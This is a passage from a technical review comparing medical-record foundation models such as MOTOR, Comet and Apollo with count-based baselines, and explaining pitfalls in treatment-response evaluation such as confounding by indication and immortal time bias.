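With one prediction per patient, at the earliest labelled visit, counts had the highest AUROC on five tasks, the language models on three and CLMBR on none. At the latest visit, counts were best on four of seven tasks, the language models on two and CLMBR on one; the team left out readmission because it had become too rare. These tallies ignore the size of each win, and some wins were probably due to chance because EHRSHOT has fewer than 7,000 patients. The count-based approach is also not always simple, since it sometimes uses TabPFN, which is itself a pretrained model. Still, the results show that crude counts retain most of the useful information for these tasks.

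One reason may be that the useful information is recent. The five most influential features in the LightGBM models all came from the past year. In a pancreatic cancer example from Gao, Wolpin and colleagues, a 66-year-old's record already contains a blocked bile duct, an infection of the bile ducts and abdominal pain. A doctor would also suspect cancer from those entries, and a simple model could find them in a short history.

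Later work has supported the second Stanford study, MOTOR, more than the first. Steinberg and colleagues tested the model on 19 time-to-event tasks, where its C-index was 4.6% higher than that of earlier methods. It also needed up to 95% fewer labelled patients to match them. MOTOR has since ranked first in FoMoH, a broad comparison by a team that had not built it, though on yes/no tasks rather than time-to-event ones. Models trained with ORA, the objective of predicting a test's date and result together, outperformed MOTOR in tests by ORA's developers.

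*Context Clues*, also from Wornow's group, examined whether models benefit from longer histories. A model with the Mamba architecture beat the previous best result on 9 of 14 EHRSHOT tasks. Predictions were worse when the gaps between events were irregular, but models that could take longer histories were less affected. FoMoH suggests that longer histories alone are not enough. Its Mamba and Llama models, which follow the *Context Clues* designs, receive no information about elapsed time, while MOTOR and CEHR-GPT, which do, came first and second. Timing is a likely explanation for the gap, but it isn't proven because the models also differ in other ways.

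### Six models on Columbia's records

FoMoH is the most careful of these comparisons because one team pretrained all the models on the same patients. The first version, by Pang and colleagues, covers 5.3 million patients at Columbia. The newest version, by Jeanselme and colleagues, covers 6.7 million and adds MIMIC-IV.

The 14 tasks consist of three hospital outcomes (a long stay, death and readmission) and 11 diagnoses in at-risk cohorts. All six foundation models have around 120 million parameters and were trained on data from the same 60% of patients. For each task, the team fitted a linear probe on up to 100,000 labelled records and tested it on up to 50,000 others. They compared the foundation models with four count-based models, made by training a logistic regression and boosted trees on each of two feature sets. The simpler set contains the patient's age and a count of each event.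 The richer set adds sums, minimums and maximums over the past day, week, month and year.

The main results are average ranks, where 1 would mean first place on every task. "Best baseline" is whichever of the four count-based models did best on a given task. With ample labelled data at Columbia, the ranks are:

| Model | Discrimination, first version | Discrimination, newest version | Calibration, newest | Gaps between groups, newest |
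|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTOR | 2.57 | 1.79 | 4.71 | 3.20 |
| CEHR-GPT | 2.07 | 3.43 | 2.86 | 3.71 |
| Best baseline | 3.43 | 3.57 | 3.00 | 6.12 |
| Llama | 6.79 | 3.79 | 3.00 | 3.80 |
| Mamba | 3.79 | 3.86 | 3.36 | 3.32 |
| CEHR-BERT | 4.86 | 4.71 | 4.64 | 3.90 |
| CORE-BEHRT | 4.86 | 6.86 | 6.43 | 3.95 |

The top-ranked model changed between versions, from CEHR-GPT, which Columbia researchers had developed, to MOTOR. The first version's ranking had eight entries, including a model transported from Stanford, and the newest has seven. Removing one entry can improve another's average rank by at most one place, so it can't explain why Llama's average rank improved from 6.79 to 3.79. A difference in data processing or retraining probably explains it. Because the ranking changed this much when the same team evaluated the same model designs, it is weak evidence of which design is best.

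The baseline's position is more stable. In both versions, only two foundation models rank above it. On MIMIC-IV, where the team ran six of the tasks, the average rank was 1.33 for MOTOR, 2.00 for CEHR-GPT and 4.33 for the best baseline.

Ranks also hide the size of the differences. These are some of the AUROCs at Columbia:

| Task | Best baseline | MOTOR | Best foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|
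| Death in hospital | 0.914 | 0.941 | 0.941 (MOTOR) |
| Readmission | 0.765 | 0.780 | 0.780 (MOTOR) |
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.714 | 0.809 | 0.809 (MOTOR) |
| Coeliac disease | 0.581 | 0.789 | 0.789 (MOTOR) |
| Lupus | 0.716 | 0.727 | 0.750 (CEHR-GPT) |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.729 | 0.762 | 0.782 (CEHR-BERT) |
| Stroke | 0.882 | 0.876 | 0.876 (MOTOR) |
| Schizophrenia | 0.807 | 0.759 | 0.759 (MOTOR) |
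| Chronic lymphocytic leukaemia | 0.720 | 0.619 | 0.650 (Mamba) |

MOTOR beat the best baseline on 11 of the 14 tasks, and CEHR-GPT did so on 8. MOTOR's mean AUROC across all the tasks was 0.785, compared with 0.757 for the baseline. About half of that lead comes from coeliac disease, where the baseline's score has a standard error of 0.042. Without coeliac disease, the averages are 0.785 and 0.770.

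### Few labels and rare diseases

Foundation models should help most when labelled patients are scarce. With only 100 labelled records per task, MOTOR's lead over the best baseline at Columbia roughly doubled, with an average AUROC of 0.69 against 0.63. But CEHR-GPT reached only 0.64 and the other four models scored between 0.59 and 0.63, so the average pretrained model was no better than counting events. Jeanselme and colleagues write that foundation models systematically outperform the baselines in this setting, except for rare conditions. They get this result by taking the best of the six models on each task, but a hospital could not know in advance which model that would be.

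With so few labels, the baseline's predicted risks were more reliable, with an average calibration error of 0.04 compared with 0.07 or 0.08 for the foundation models. In the first version, the baseline's average rank for calibration with few labels was 1.79, the best of all the entries. One plausible cause is that a regression with 768 inputs and 100 patients fits noise and becomes overconfident. With 100,000 labels, nearly all the models had an average error of about 0.01, so the calibration ranks in the table reflect very small differences.

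MOTOR's calibration rank worsened from 2.93 in the first version to 4.71 in the newest, but the change may have little to do with the model. The first version measured calibration with the Brier score, which also depends on how well a model separates high-risk from low-risk patients. The newest ranks appear to be based on expected calibration error, which doesn't.

The team's other main criticism is that foundation models do badly on rare conditions, such as stroke and chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, which both have a prevalence below 1%. They suggest that failing to predict a code that hardly ever appears adds almost nothing to the pretraining loss, so the representation may not contain what distinguishes these patients. The probe also has few cases to learn from. If one patient in 1,000 has the disease, 100,000 labelled records contain about 100 cases, from which the regression must estimate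 768 weights. A random sample of 100 records would have a 90% chance of containing no cases.

The detailed results support this criticism only partly. Coeliac disease and lupus appear to be about as rare as the leukaemia, since all three have Brier scores around 0.001, roughly the score from predicting the prevalence for everyone when 0.1% of patients have the disease. With ample labels, the best foundation model beat the baseline clearly on coeliac disease, by 0.034 on lupus, and also on pancreatic cancer, which affected roughly 0.3% of patients. For stroke, MOTOR was only 0.006 behind at Columbia and led by 0.731 to 0.688 on MIMIC-IV. The leukaemia was the only rare disease on which foundation models did much worse than the baseline, and the test set had perhaps 50 cases of it. The weakness may well be real when labels are scarce, but rarity alone doesn't predict which diseases these models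 do poorly on.

### Gaps between groups of patients

The baseline did worst on differences between groups. For each task, Jeanselme and colleagues calculated

gap = largest |AUROC in a group − AUROC in everyone else|

for groups defined by sex, race and use of healthcare. The average gap was 0.14 for the baseline and 0.06 for MOTOR. For heart attacks, the baseline's AUROC differed by 0.261 between patients with different levels of healthcare use, while MOTOR's differed by 0.081. This makes sense if pretraining on millions of records helps a model to interpret short or unusual histories, which give a count-based model little to work with.

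A small gap can also mean that a model predicts equally poorly for every group. CORE-BEHRT had the worst discrimination of all the models but still ranked well ahead of the baseline on gaps. Some of the baseline's figures also need checking. For pancreatic cancer, its reported gap between men and women was 0.382. With an overall AUROC of 0.729, that would mean predictions were close to chance for one sex and excellent for the other. The comparison by race covers only Black and White patients, and Columbia's records lack race for 62% of patients.

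FoMoH also acknowledges that it tested no time-to-event tasks and no models much larger than 120 million parameters. The models used different inputs, which complicates the comparison. CEHR-GPT, for example, did well without laboratory tests, perhaps because such tests add little or because its way of encoding time made up for their absence.

### How the choice of baseline decides the result

FoMoH reports the scores of all four count-based models, so it is possible to see how MOTOR would have looked against each one alone. Its own average AUROC was 0.785:

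| Opponent | Opponent's average AUROC | Tasks on which MOTOR did better |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, age and counts | 0.614 | 13 of 14 |
| Logistic regression, richer features | 0.628 | 13 of 14 |
| Boosted trees, age and counts | 0.718 | 13 of 14 |
| Boosted trees, richer features | 0.745 | 12 of 14 |
| Best of the four on each task | 0.757 | 11 of 14 |

MOTOR's lead over the best of the four is 0.03, but a paper that included only the first regression could have reported a lead of 0.17. The last row slightly understates how well MOTOR compares with the baseline, because the baseline method for each task was chosen using the test results. For example, the baseline beat MOTOR on schizophrenia using boosted trees with the simpler features. With the richer features, which did better on most tasks, the baseline's AUROC was 0.752 and MOTOR's was 0.759.

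The regressions are suspiciously weak. For lupus, they scored 0.395 and 0.452, worse than guessing. Other teams have got far more out of the same method. Chen, Pekis and Brown (2025), in *Building the EHR Foundation Model via Next Event Prediction*, trained language models to predict the next event in a patient's record and tested them on EHRSHOT's six diagnosis tasks. The table gives AUROCs for their largest model, with 8 billion parameters, and its opponents:

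| Disease | Their 8B model | CLMBR | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.65 | 0.729 | 0.678 | 0.725 | 0.741 |
| Lupus | 0.71 | 0.747 | 0.793 | 0.703 | 0.587 |
| High cholesterol | 0.66 | 0.675 | 0.720 | 0.699 | 0.625 |
| Hypertension | 0.72 | 0.718 | 0.689 | 0.637 | 0.627 |
| Coeliac disease | 0.59 | 0.557 | 0.758 | 0.723 | 0.639 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.82 | 0.813 | 0.856 | 0.824 | 0.885 |

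In Chen, Pekis and Brown's results, the best count-based model beat their model on five of the six tasks, as did logistic regression alone. A random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, did best on pancreatic cancer by a clear margin. They nevertheless describe their model as the state of the art for hypertension, coeliac disease and pancreatic cancer, and as better than the count-based models on four of the six tasks.

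The random forest is not a strong baseline in general. It averages 0.684 over the six diseases, slightly below the 8B model's 0.692, while logistic regression averages 0.749. The result on pancreatic cancer therefore shows that the best of several simple methods is hard to beat on any single disease, especially when a test contains few cases. It doesn't show that random forests are the right method.

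The 8B model was trained mostly on data from cancer patients, which put it at a disadvantage on general hospital tasks. It looked better at predicting cancer survival. Among 24,950 patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, its C-index was higher than the previous best in six of ten groups defined by cancer type and stage, equal in two and lower in two.

Established clinical risk scores can be much easier to beat. ALADYNOULLI is a statistical model that describes patients through 21 recurring patterns of disease and predicts 348 diseases from past diagnoses, age and genetic risk. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Bayesian Framework Integrates Health Records and Genetics to Predict Risk* (2026) reports an area under the curve of 0.782 for breast cancer within one year, against 0.549 for the Gail model. That gap is very large for this field, but the Gail model is barely better than chance here.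 It uses a few facts, such as a woman's age, family history and past biopsies, and doctors normally use it to estimate risk over five years or a lifetime. ALADYNOULLI also uses genetic data and the full list of diagnoses, and at a one-year horizon those diagnoses may include signs that doctors already suspect cancer.

The comparison is still useful to a clinic that relies on the Gail model, but it can't show that the clinic needs a foundation model, because ALADYNOULLI is much closer to conventional statistics. Its developers describe its predictions as complementing those of Delphi-2M, a foundation model for more than 1,000 diseases, and ASCO AI in Oncology does not report that ALADYNOULLI outperformed Delphi-2M.

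A model using only age and sex is the easiest baseline to beat, but without that comparison a weak model can look good, as with RAVEN's high AUROC for prostate cancer. A model that can't beat this baseline has learned nothing useful from the record, though a model may beat it and still be worse than boosted trees.

The other extreme is a neural network with the foundation model's architecture, trained from scratch for one task. It is the best check on what pretraining adds, but few studies test it fairly, because training a separate network for each task takes a lot of compute.

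### Do linear probes undersell foundation models?

FoMoH may put foundation models at a disadvantage by testing them with a linear probe. The probe can only form a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in a model's representation, while boosted trees can capture thresholds and combinations of features. The representation could therefore contain information that the probe can't use.

Gao, Wolpin and colleagues tested this by replacing the probe on CLMBR's representations with more flexible methods, LightGBM and TabPFN. CLMBR still won none of the eight tasks at the earliest visit, so the probe's limits don't seem to explain its losses there.

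Fine-tuning can change the representation itself. Jeanselme and colleagues fine-tuned CEHR-GPT, MOTOR and Llama on three tasks where at least one foundation model had lost to the baseline. Even with 100,000 labelled records, this didn't consistently close the gap. At Columbia, it didn't improve MOTOR's or Llama's predictions of stroke, and on MIMIC-IV it worsened predictions of stroke and fatty liver disease. Fine-tuning MOTOR had also made little difference in Steinberg and colleagues' own tests.

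These results weaken the objection but don't rule it out. Fine-tuning can easily overfit when a disease has few cases, so a failure on stroke is weak evidence about common conditions. Also, none of the three models uses masked pretraining, and Pang and colleagues expected fine-tuning to help masked models most because they aren't trained to predict the distant future. The fine-tuned BERT model roughly matched RAVEN at NYU Langone, which is consistent with this expectation, but nobody reported its score with a linear probe.

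Linear probes also take less time to run, which AUROC doesn't measure. Building the features and fitting the four count-based models took 11 days at Columbia, while MOTOR needed 1.5 days for pretraining and 0.3 days for all the probes. These figures exclude earlier attempts at pretraining, and MOTOR ran on expensive graphics processors. Still, a hospital that wants predictions for dozens of outcomes could find the foundation model cheaper than the count-based models.

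### The evidence from scale

The other objection is that 120 million parameters and a single hospital's records are too little. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of this. Its three models, called Comet, have 62 million, 119 million and 1 billion parameters and were trained on 115 billion medical events from 118 million patients. The data came from Cosmos, a database that the records company Epic compiles from 310 health systems.

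Before training them, the team trained many smaller models to find the best way to spend a given amount of computation C. The best number of parameters N and of training tokens D followed

N = A × C^0.520 and D = B × C^0.512

where A and B are constants. Ten times as much computation therefore calls for a model about 3.3 times as large and about 3.3 times as many tokens. The optimum was around 1,000 tokens per parameter, so these models need a great deal of data for their size. The largest model processed 1.7 trillion tokens, which means that it went through its 136 billion tokens of training records about 12 times.

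Comet predicts by simulating each patient's future, without labelled examples. Its opponents were regressions, boosted trees and, on some tasks, a neural network, all trained on up to 5 million labelled histories per task. Counting the AUROCs in the detailed results gives this record for the 1-billion-parameter model against the best opponent:

| Group of tasks | Comet better | Tied | Comet worse |
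|---|---|---|---|
| Complications and test results in type 2 diabetes | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Complications in hypertension | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Complications in high cholesterol | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Flare-ups of a chronic disease | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| First diagnosis of six diseases | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Telling similar diseases apart | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Waxler and colleagues conclude that Comet generally outperformed or matched the task-specific models. The total of 38 wins, 2 ties and 22 losses fits that description, but without the last row Comet has 20 wins, 2 ties and 22 losses. All the patients in that row later received one of nine liver, bile duct and pancreas diagnoses or one of nine rheumatic ones, and the task was to predict which. The task-specific models had been trained to identify each disease in a much wider pool of patients, and in this narrow group they scored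 between 0.438 and 0.609, close to chance. For pancreatic cancer, the task-specific model scored 0.481 and Comet 0.818. Task-specific models trained on patients with similar diseases would have been a better test.

Performance still clearly improved with scale. The largest model had a higher AUROC than the smallest on 61 of the 62 tasks in the table. On the 44 tasks outside the last row, the smallest model beat its comparison model 6 times, the middle one 11 times and the largest 20 times. For readmission, the AUROC was 0.706 for the smallest model, 0.723 for the middle one and 0.770 for the largest, against 0.718 for the best comparison model. The middle model is about the size of those in FoMoH, so FoMoH may well understate what larger models can do.

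Comet needed over 200 times as much computation as its smallest version, and more patients than any hospital has, to match boosted trees. The comparison is a little unfair to Comet, since the simpler models were trained on up to 5 million labelled histories for every task. Models trained on the few thousand that a hospital might have would be much weaker, and Comet needs no labels. But the hospital would have to get Comet from Epic, which offers Cosmos tools only to health systems that contribute data. Parameters, tokens and computation also grew together, so the trend doesn't show which of them matters most.

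Some of Comet's high scores come from tasks that are easier than their names suggest. In the high-cholesterol group, 20% of patients had a heart failure code within one year, and Comet's AUROC was 0.925. In the separate test of first diagnoses, only 1.3% developed heart failure in two years. Patients who take cholesterol drugs are older and less healthy than average, but hardly by enough to explain the difference, so many of the positives must be repeat entries for people who already had heart failure. The same probably applies to nerve damage in diabetes, where 34% were positive within a year.

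The tests of first diagnoses avoid this problem. Comet had the lower AUROC for five of the six diseases but the higher AUPRC for all six, for example 0.184 against 0.125 for heart failure. This is probably because Comet used only 60 rollouts per patient, which leaves many low-risk patients tied at a predicted risk of zero. Such ties lower the AUROC but have little effect on the AUPRC. Waxler and colleagues found that adding simulations helped these tasks most. SCOPE or REACH might recover some of the lost AUROC with less computation.

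Comet's advantage was more consistent for hospital operations. It predicted the length of a hospital stay with an average error of 2.85 days, compared with 3.34 for a neural network trained on that task and 3.57 for boosted trees. The choice of comparison model matters here too, since Comet's lead over the network was about a third smaller than its lead over the trees. The network had the same architecture as the medium-sized Comet model, but the team limited its training to 1.28 million samples, so it may not have reached its best performance. Comet also forecast the number of office, emergency and hospital visits more accurately than the comparison models.

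The Comet evaluation also didn't adjust for censoring. Its test of heart and artery disease in people with diabetes shrinks from 20,653 patients at one year to 12,331 at three, probably because many had too short a record. The share with the outcome rises from 14% to 35%. If patients whose records ended early were excluded unless they had already had the outcome, the 35% is too high and the models were compared on an unusual group of patients.

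Comet did worst at predicting exact laboratory values. After a change in diabetes medication, its forecast of HbA1c two to four months later was off by an average of 1.21 percentage points, compared with 1.05 for the best supervised model. For total cholesterol, the errors were 43 mg/dL for Comet and 31 mg/dL for the supervised model. Comet sorts each test's results into ten bins and draws a random value from the predicted bin, which adds error even when the bin is right. These errors matter for judging whether a drug is working, a question that the evaluation of Apollo, another foundation model, addresses more directly.

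## Treatment-response tasks and the Apollo evaluation

Apollo draws on more kinds of data than most of the models described so far. Zhang, Ding and colleagues trained and tested it on 25 billion records from 7.2 million patients of Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Massachusetts (*A multimodal and temporal foundation model for virtual patient representations*, 2026). The records cover more than three decades and 28 kinds of data, including doctors' notes, images, drugs and laboratory results. The dataset averages about 3,500 records per patient, compared with about 1,000 events for Comet, although the two teams may count entries differently.

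Apollo encodes each kind of data separately and compresses a patient's whole history into one embedding. The team held out 1.4 million patients for testing and built 322 tasks. An earlier evaluation by the same team had 246:

| Group of tasks | Earlier evaluation | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New disease, up to five years ahead | 87 | 95 |
| Disease progression | 56 | 78 |
| Treatment response | 100 | 59 |
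| Adverse events of treatment | – | 17 |
| Hospital operations | 3 | 12 |
| Retrieval | – | 61 |

The retrieval tasks test Apollo as a search engine, for example for finding similar patients, so only the other 261 tasks involve predicting an outcome. Treatment response is the only group that shrank. Some of its tasks may have moved to the adverse-event group, which alone could change the average treatment-response score.

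The average AUROC in the earlier evaluation was 0.77, so the higher scores that summaries often quote aren't typical. For example, CAP Today's *Pathology informatics selected abstracts* (2026) mentions an AUROC of 0.87 for death from melanoma and a balanced accuracy of 0.97 for dependence on dialysis in hospital. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so, like the AUROC, it doesn't show how many alerts would be false.

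### Age and sex as the opponent

The team reports that Apollo did significantly better than a model using only age and sex on 74 of the 95 new-disease tasks. In predicting survival among patients treated with trastuzumab, a breast cancer drug, Apollo had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.66 for the age-and-sex model.

The 74 wins are far too many to be due to chance, so the records contain useful information beyond age and sex. On the other 21 tasks, Apollo may add little, or the diseases may be too rare for a difference to show up. Significance also doesn't measure the size of a gain, because even a tiny improvement can be significant in a test set of 1.4 million patients.

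The trastuzumab comparison is less informative than it looks. Trastuzumab is an antibody against HER2, a protein that some tumours produce in excess, and most people who take it are women with breast cancer. Sex therefore hardly separates these patients, and age does so only moderately. Whether the cancer has spread matters much more.

Suppose 1,000 people take the drug, 700 with early cancer and 300 whose cancer has spread, and that 21 of the 700 and 135 of the 300 die during the study period. A model that used only whether the cancer had spread would have an AUROC of 0.83. Much of the difference between 0.66 and 0.93 could therefore come from information that every oncologist already has.

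In *The Patient Puzzle*, the company Turbine used about 800 cases with known treatments and outcomes from the Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour data. A simple regression on just three facts, the cancer's stage, its type and the name of the drug, reached an AUROC of about 0.75.

The weak baseline may also explain why Apollo's earlier results showed a larger lead for cancer progression and treatment response than for new cancers. Apollo beat a baseline of age and sex by 9% for new cancers, 18% for progression and 16% for treatment response. Age is a good predictor of who will get cancer but a much poorer predictor of which cancer patients will do badly. The lead can therefore grow because the baseline gets worse, even if Apollo is no better at these tasks.

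According to the earlier evaluation, Apollo also beat models using clinical text and models trained separately for each task, which are better baselines. For trastuzumab, the most useful baseline would be a regression on stage, tumour size, hormone receptor status, earlier treatment and general fitness.

### Building one treatment-response task

Researchers have to construct a "treatment response" outcome from entries that staff made for other purposes. In an invented example, a doctor diagnoses a 58-year-old woman with HER2-positive breast cancer on 10 January and orders trastuzumab on 1 March. She has her first infusion on 8 March.

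An infusion record is better evidence of treatment than an order, since patients sometimes refuse trastuzumab or become too ill to receive it. But the record will be missing if a patient has her infusions at a clinic outside the hospital system. Researchers also need to find the first dose, because if they include people who have already taken the drug for two years, they select those who tolerated it and survived. Doctors usually combine trastuzumab with chemotherapy, so a patient's outcome reflects the combination.

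Some tasks use the treatment a patient received as the outcome to predict. *TRAPS* (2026) uses gene activity in a tumour to predict whether the patient received a targeted drug or radiotherapy. The paper stresses that these labels capture the treatment given and "not a measured response of the tumour". A high score on such a task would mean that the model had learned how doctors choose treatments.

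Follow-up for this woman could start at the diagnosis, the order or the first infusion. The first infusion is usually the best choice for a question about people on the drug, with the model's input ending just before it. Starting follow-up in January would count two months of survival before she had received any trastuzumab.

**What counts as a response?** Each of the usual outcomes also depends on things other than the drug:

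| Outcome | What else affects it |
|---|---|
| Survival | Other illnesses and later treatments |
| Change of drug | Side effects, cost, or the planned end of a course |
| Laboratory value | Ordinary variation, and who gets tested |
| Tumour size on a scan | When doctors order the scan and how they measure the tumour |

A change of drug is especially hard to interpret. Doctors normally give trastuzumab for about a year in early breast cancer, so a woman who stops after 12 months has probably completed her treatment, while one who stops after three months may have a growing tumour or a weakening heart. *TwinWeaver* (2026), a framework for forecasting the course of cancer, treats therapy switching, progression and survival as separate outcomes, which avoids mixing these cases.

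With laboratory values, ordinary variation can also look like a response to treatment. Suppose a man's HbA1c varies around 7.8%, and his doctor adds a diabetes drug on a day when it is 8.3%. His next result will probably be close to 7.8% even if the drug does nothing. If the task defines a response as a fall of 0.5 percentage points, he may count as a responder. A model could predict many such responses by finding patients whose last value was unusually high for them.

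Missing follow-up can distort estimates of both treatment response and survival. Suppose 100 patients start a drug, 20 die before their first scan, and the tumour shrinks in 40 of the remaining 80. The response rate is 50% among patients with a scan but 40% among all who started treatment. Excluding the 20 who died removes the patients for whom the drug worked least well. For survival, the main concern is patients who move to a hospice or another hospital, because their deaths may be missing from the record.

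### Doing well on a drug and doing better because of it

A model can define all of these things carefully and still not predict whether a drug will help. For a patient with characteristics x, the benefit is

benefit(x) = risk without the drug(x) − risk with the drug(x)

A task that includes only treated patients estimates the risk with the drug. It contains no information about the risk without the drug, because every patient received it. The team earlier described its treatment tasks as "therapy-outcome pairs", which suggests that they include only treated patients.

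Oncologists call a marker prognostic if it indicates how a patient will do, and predictive if it indicates how much a particular treatment will help. The terms are easy to confuse because both count as prediction in machine learning.

Suppose a drug prevents exactly the same number of deaths in two groups of 500 patients:

| Group | Deaths without the drug | Deaths with the drug | Deaths prevented |
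|---|---|---|---|
| Early cancer | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Advanced cancer | 490 | 440 | 50 |

Suppose all 1,000 patients now receive the drug, and a model predicts their risk of death using only the group each patient is in. It assigns a high risk to 440 of the 450 who die and a low risk to 490 of the 550 who survive. Its AUROC is 0.93, the same as Apollo's for trastuzumab, even though the drug lowers every patient's risk by ten percentage points. The model is excellent at predicting who will survive on the drug, but its predictions don't show who gains more from it.

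The AUROC would still be 0.93 if the drug had no effect and the same 10 and 440 patients would have died without it.

A reader could mistake "predicted responder" for "patient who should get the drug". If a hospital gave the drug only to the early group, it would save money but lose 50 patients with advanced cancer.

Whether a drug "works equally" in two groups also depends on how one measures the benefit. Suppose another drug halves everyone's risk of death, from 4% to 2% in one group and from 80% to 40% in another. It prevents 2 deaths per 100 people in the first group and 40 per 100 in the second, yet the first group would look like the better responders because 98% of them survive. In this case, prognosis does help identify who benefits most, because the patients with the worse outlook benefit more.

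### Doctors choose who gets the drug

Doctors prescribe drugs according to how ill a patient is and what they expect to happen. Adding untreated patients for comparison would therefore give a distorted estimate of a drug's effect, a problem called confounding by indication.

Suppose a drug reduces the risk of death by a fifth in both severe and mild illness, but doctors give it mainly to the severely ill:

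| Illness | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Mild | 100 | 8 (8%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All | 500 | 168 (34%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

Anyone who looked only at the last row would conclude that the drug nearly doubles the death rate. A model trained on these patients without information about severity would learn the same thing. Its predictions could be perfectly calibrated, because 34% of treated patients do die. Adding more patients would only reduce the margin of error around the same wrong answer.

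The bias can also favor the treatment. Doctors often avoid giving harsh chemotherapy to frail patients, who die sooner on average, and this makes the chemotherapy look better than it is.

If the inputs show how ill each patient is, the model can compare equally ill patients and recover the correct reduction of a fifth. Apollo has an advantage over models that use only codes, because notes and scans record more of what the doctor knew. It is uncertain how much of the confounding this removes, because a doctor who withholds a drug from a patient who looks exhausted may never write down the reason.

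Hospital records may also contain few untreated patients who resemble those given trastuzumab. Most breast cancer patients who don't receive the drug have tumours without excess HER2, and others have hearts too weak to risk the damage it can cause. No method of adjustment can make up for the shortage of comparable patients, so a model predicting what would have happened to the 58-year-old woman without trastuzumab would have to extrapolate from people with a different disease.

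Explanations of a model's predictions don't rule out confounding. Zhang and colleagues used feature attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction, and found that the important inputs made clinical sense. This is a reasonable check for blatant errors, but confounders usually make clinical sense too. For example, a drug given for severe illness is a sensible sign of severe illness. In its comments on Apollo, CAP Today warns that AI systems in pathology have sometimes relied on confounded correlations instead of biological signals.

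### Time in which nobody can die

Starting follow-up at the wrong time can make a useless drug look very effective. Suppose doctors diagnose a cancer in 1,000 patients, and 200 die within six months. Half of the 800 survivors then start a drug that does nothing. Over the next six months, 80 of the 400 patients in each group die.

An analyst who starts the clock at diagnosis and sorts patients by whether they ever took the drug finds these one-year death rates:

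treated: 80 / 400 = 20%

untreated: (200 + 80) / 600 = 47%

The drug only seems to prevent more than half of all deaths because treated patients had to survive six months to receive it. Statisticians call this period immortal time because none of those patients could die during it. Starting follow-up at six months in both groups gives the correct result, 20% mortality in each.

Immortal time can also distort a task that includes only treated patients. If the task is to predict survival for one year after diagnosis, a patient whose first infusion came in month 11 must have survived until then, so she could die only in the last month. A model given the infusion date could predict her survival from the delay alone. Even without that date, the result would mislead a newly diagnosed patient, because the risk of death is 20% among people who later took the drug but 36% among everyone diagnosed.

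### Other models that predict response or simulate treatment

The claims for newer models range from forecasting what will happen to simulating what would happen under another treatment. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Medical world models in healthcare*, review systems that model how a patient's state changes over time. They separate four things that such a system might do:

1. It forecasts the patient's future.
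2. It simulates the future given a particular treatment.
3. It compares what would happen to the same patient under different treatments.
4. It uses such comparisons to plan care.

The step from simulation to comparison is the hardest to justify. A model trained on records learns

Pr(outcome | history, drug given)

This is the risk among similar patients whose doctors chose the drug. The comparison requires the risk if everyone with that history received the drug. The two are equal only if, among patients with the same recorded history, the doctor's choice is unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome. In the example of severe and mild illness, a model without data on severity would simulate a 34% risk with the drug and 18% without it, and both simulated futures might look realistic. Fan and colleagues similarly note that generative models can produce plausible futures that aren't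 clinically valid. Only 14 of their 300 sources met their strict definition of a medical world model, and they judge most of the evidence to be retrospective, limited to one task or preclinical.

*NOAH*'s claims go furthest on this scale. *NOAH* (2026) presents a generative model built from 559 million events in the records of 299,000 patients across the MIMIC datasets, and says it is capable of "counterfactual intervention simulation". The strong results in its summary are for clinical outcomes, 15 ICD chapters, 29 comorbidities and time-to-event prediction. These results can all be checked against what happened to real patients, but they don't test what would have happened under another treatment.

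Confounding is also likely to be severe in MIMIC's intensive care data. Doctors give vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, to patients in shock. Deleting the vasopressor from a simulated record could lower the predicted risk of death only because patients who don't need the drug are less ill.

Removing treatments from a model's input is still a useful way to test whether the model relies on them. The evaluation of *Saga* (2026), another patient world model, includes such a test alongside its scores for progression and survival. If predictions get worse, the model was using the treatment data, but it may have been using it as a sign of how ill the patient was.

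Oncoformer, a model published in July 2026, combines health records with chest X-rays from 3.67 million people in China. Its AUROC was 0.956 for diagnosing cancer and 0.869 for predicting it up to a year ahead. It also infers a tumour's stage, forecasts treatment response and divides patients with ten types of cancer into groups that differ in survival without recurrence. The staging result is probably the most convincing, because the team checked it against pathology after surgery. But staging could also explain the treatment-response and survival results, since a model that can infer the stage can separate patients by outcome on almost any treatment. A significant difference between the groups (p < 0.01) therefore doesn't show that they should receive different treatments.

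The company Tempus makes both kinds of claim in *oFM*, the product page for an oncology model built on data from 1.67 million patients. It offers to identify the patients who benefit from experimental drugs, and to estimate the baseline risk of progression so that the groups in a trial are balanced. Accurate prognosis is enough for balancing groups, but identifying who benefits requires evidence about treatment effects, which a high AUROC among treated patients can't provide.

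Tempus also presents a study with a more careful design. In *Biology-Informed Predictive Modeling and Resistance Monitoring in Trastuzumab Deruxtecan–Treated Metastatic Breast Cancer*, Wheeler, Žiberna and colleagues (2026) developed a survival model for patients on trastuzumab deruxtecan, which links the antibody trastuzumab to a chemotherapy drug. They also set out to assess whether the model's score is specific to that treatment.

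Such a check applies the same score to patients on another drug. Suppose patients with good and poor scores have death rates of 20% and 50% on drug A, and 30% and 60% on drug B. The score is then purely prognostic, since drug A is ten percentage points better for both groups. If the rates on drug B were instead 40% and 50%, drug A would be 20 points better for patients with good scores and no better for the rest. This comparison is stronger evidence than a survival curve for drug A alone, but it still depends on why doctors gave some patients A and others B.

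### Testing a causal claim

Randomised trials solve this problem because chance, not a doctor, decides who gets the drug. To test a model, researchers can take a completed trial whose patients were not in the training data, and have the model estimate each patient's benefit from information recorded before treatment. They then divide the patients by predicted benefit and compare the two arms within each group. An invented trial of 2,000 patients might give:

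| Predicted benefit | Deaths without the drug | Deaths with the drug | Observed benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher half | 100 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 10 points |
| Lower half | 75 of 500 | 70 of 500 | 1 point |

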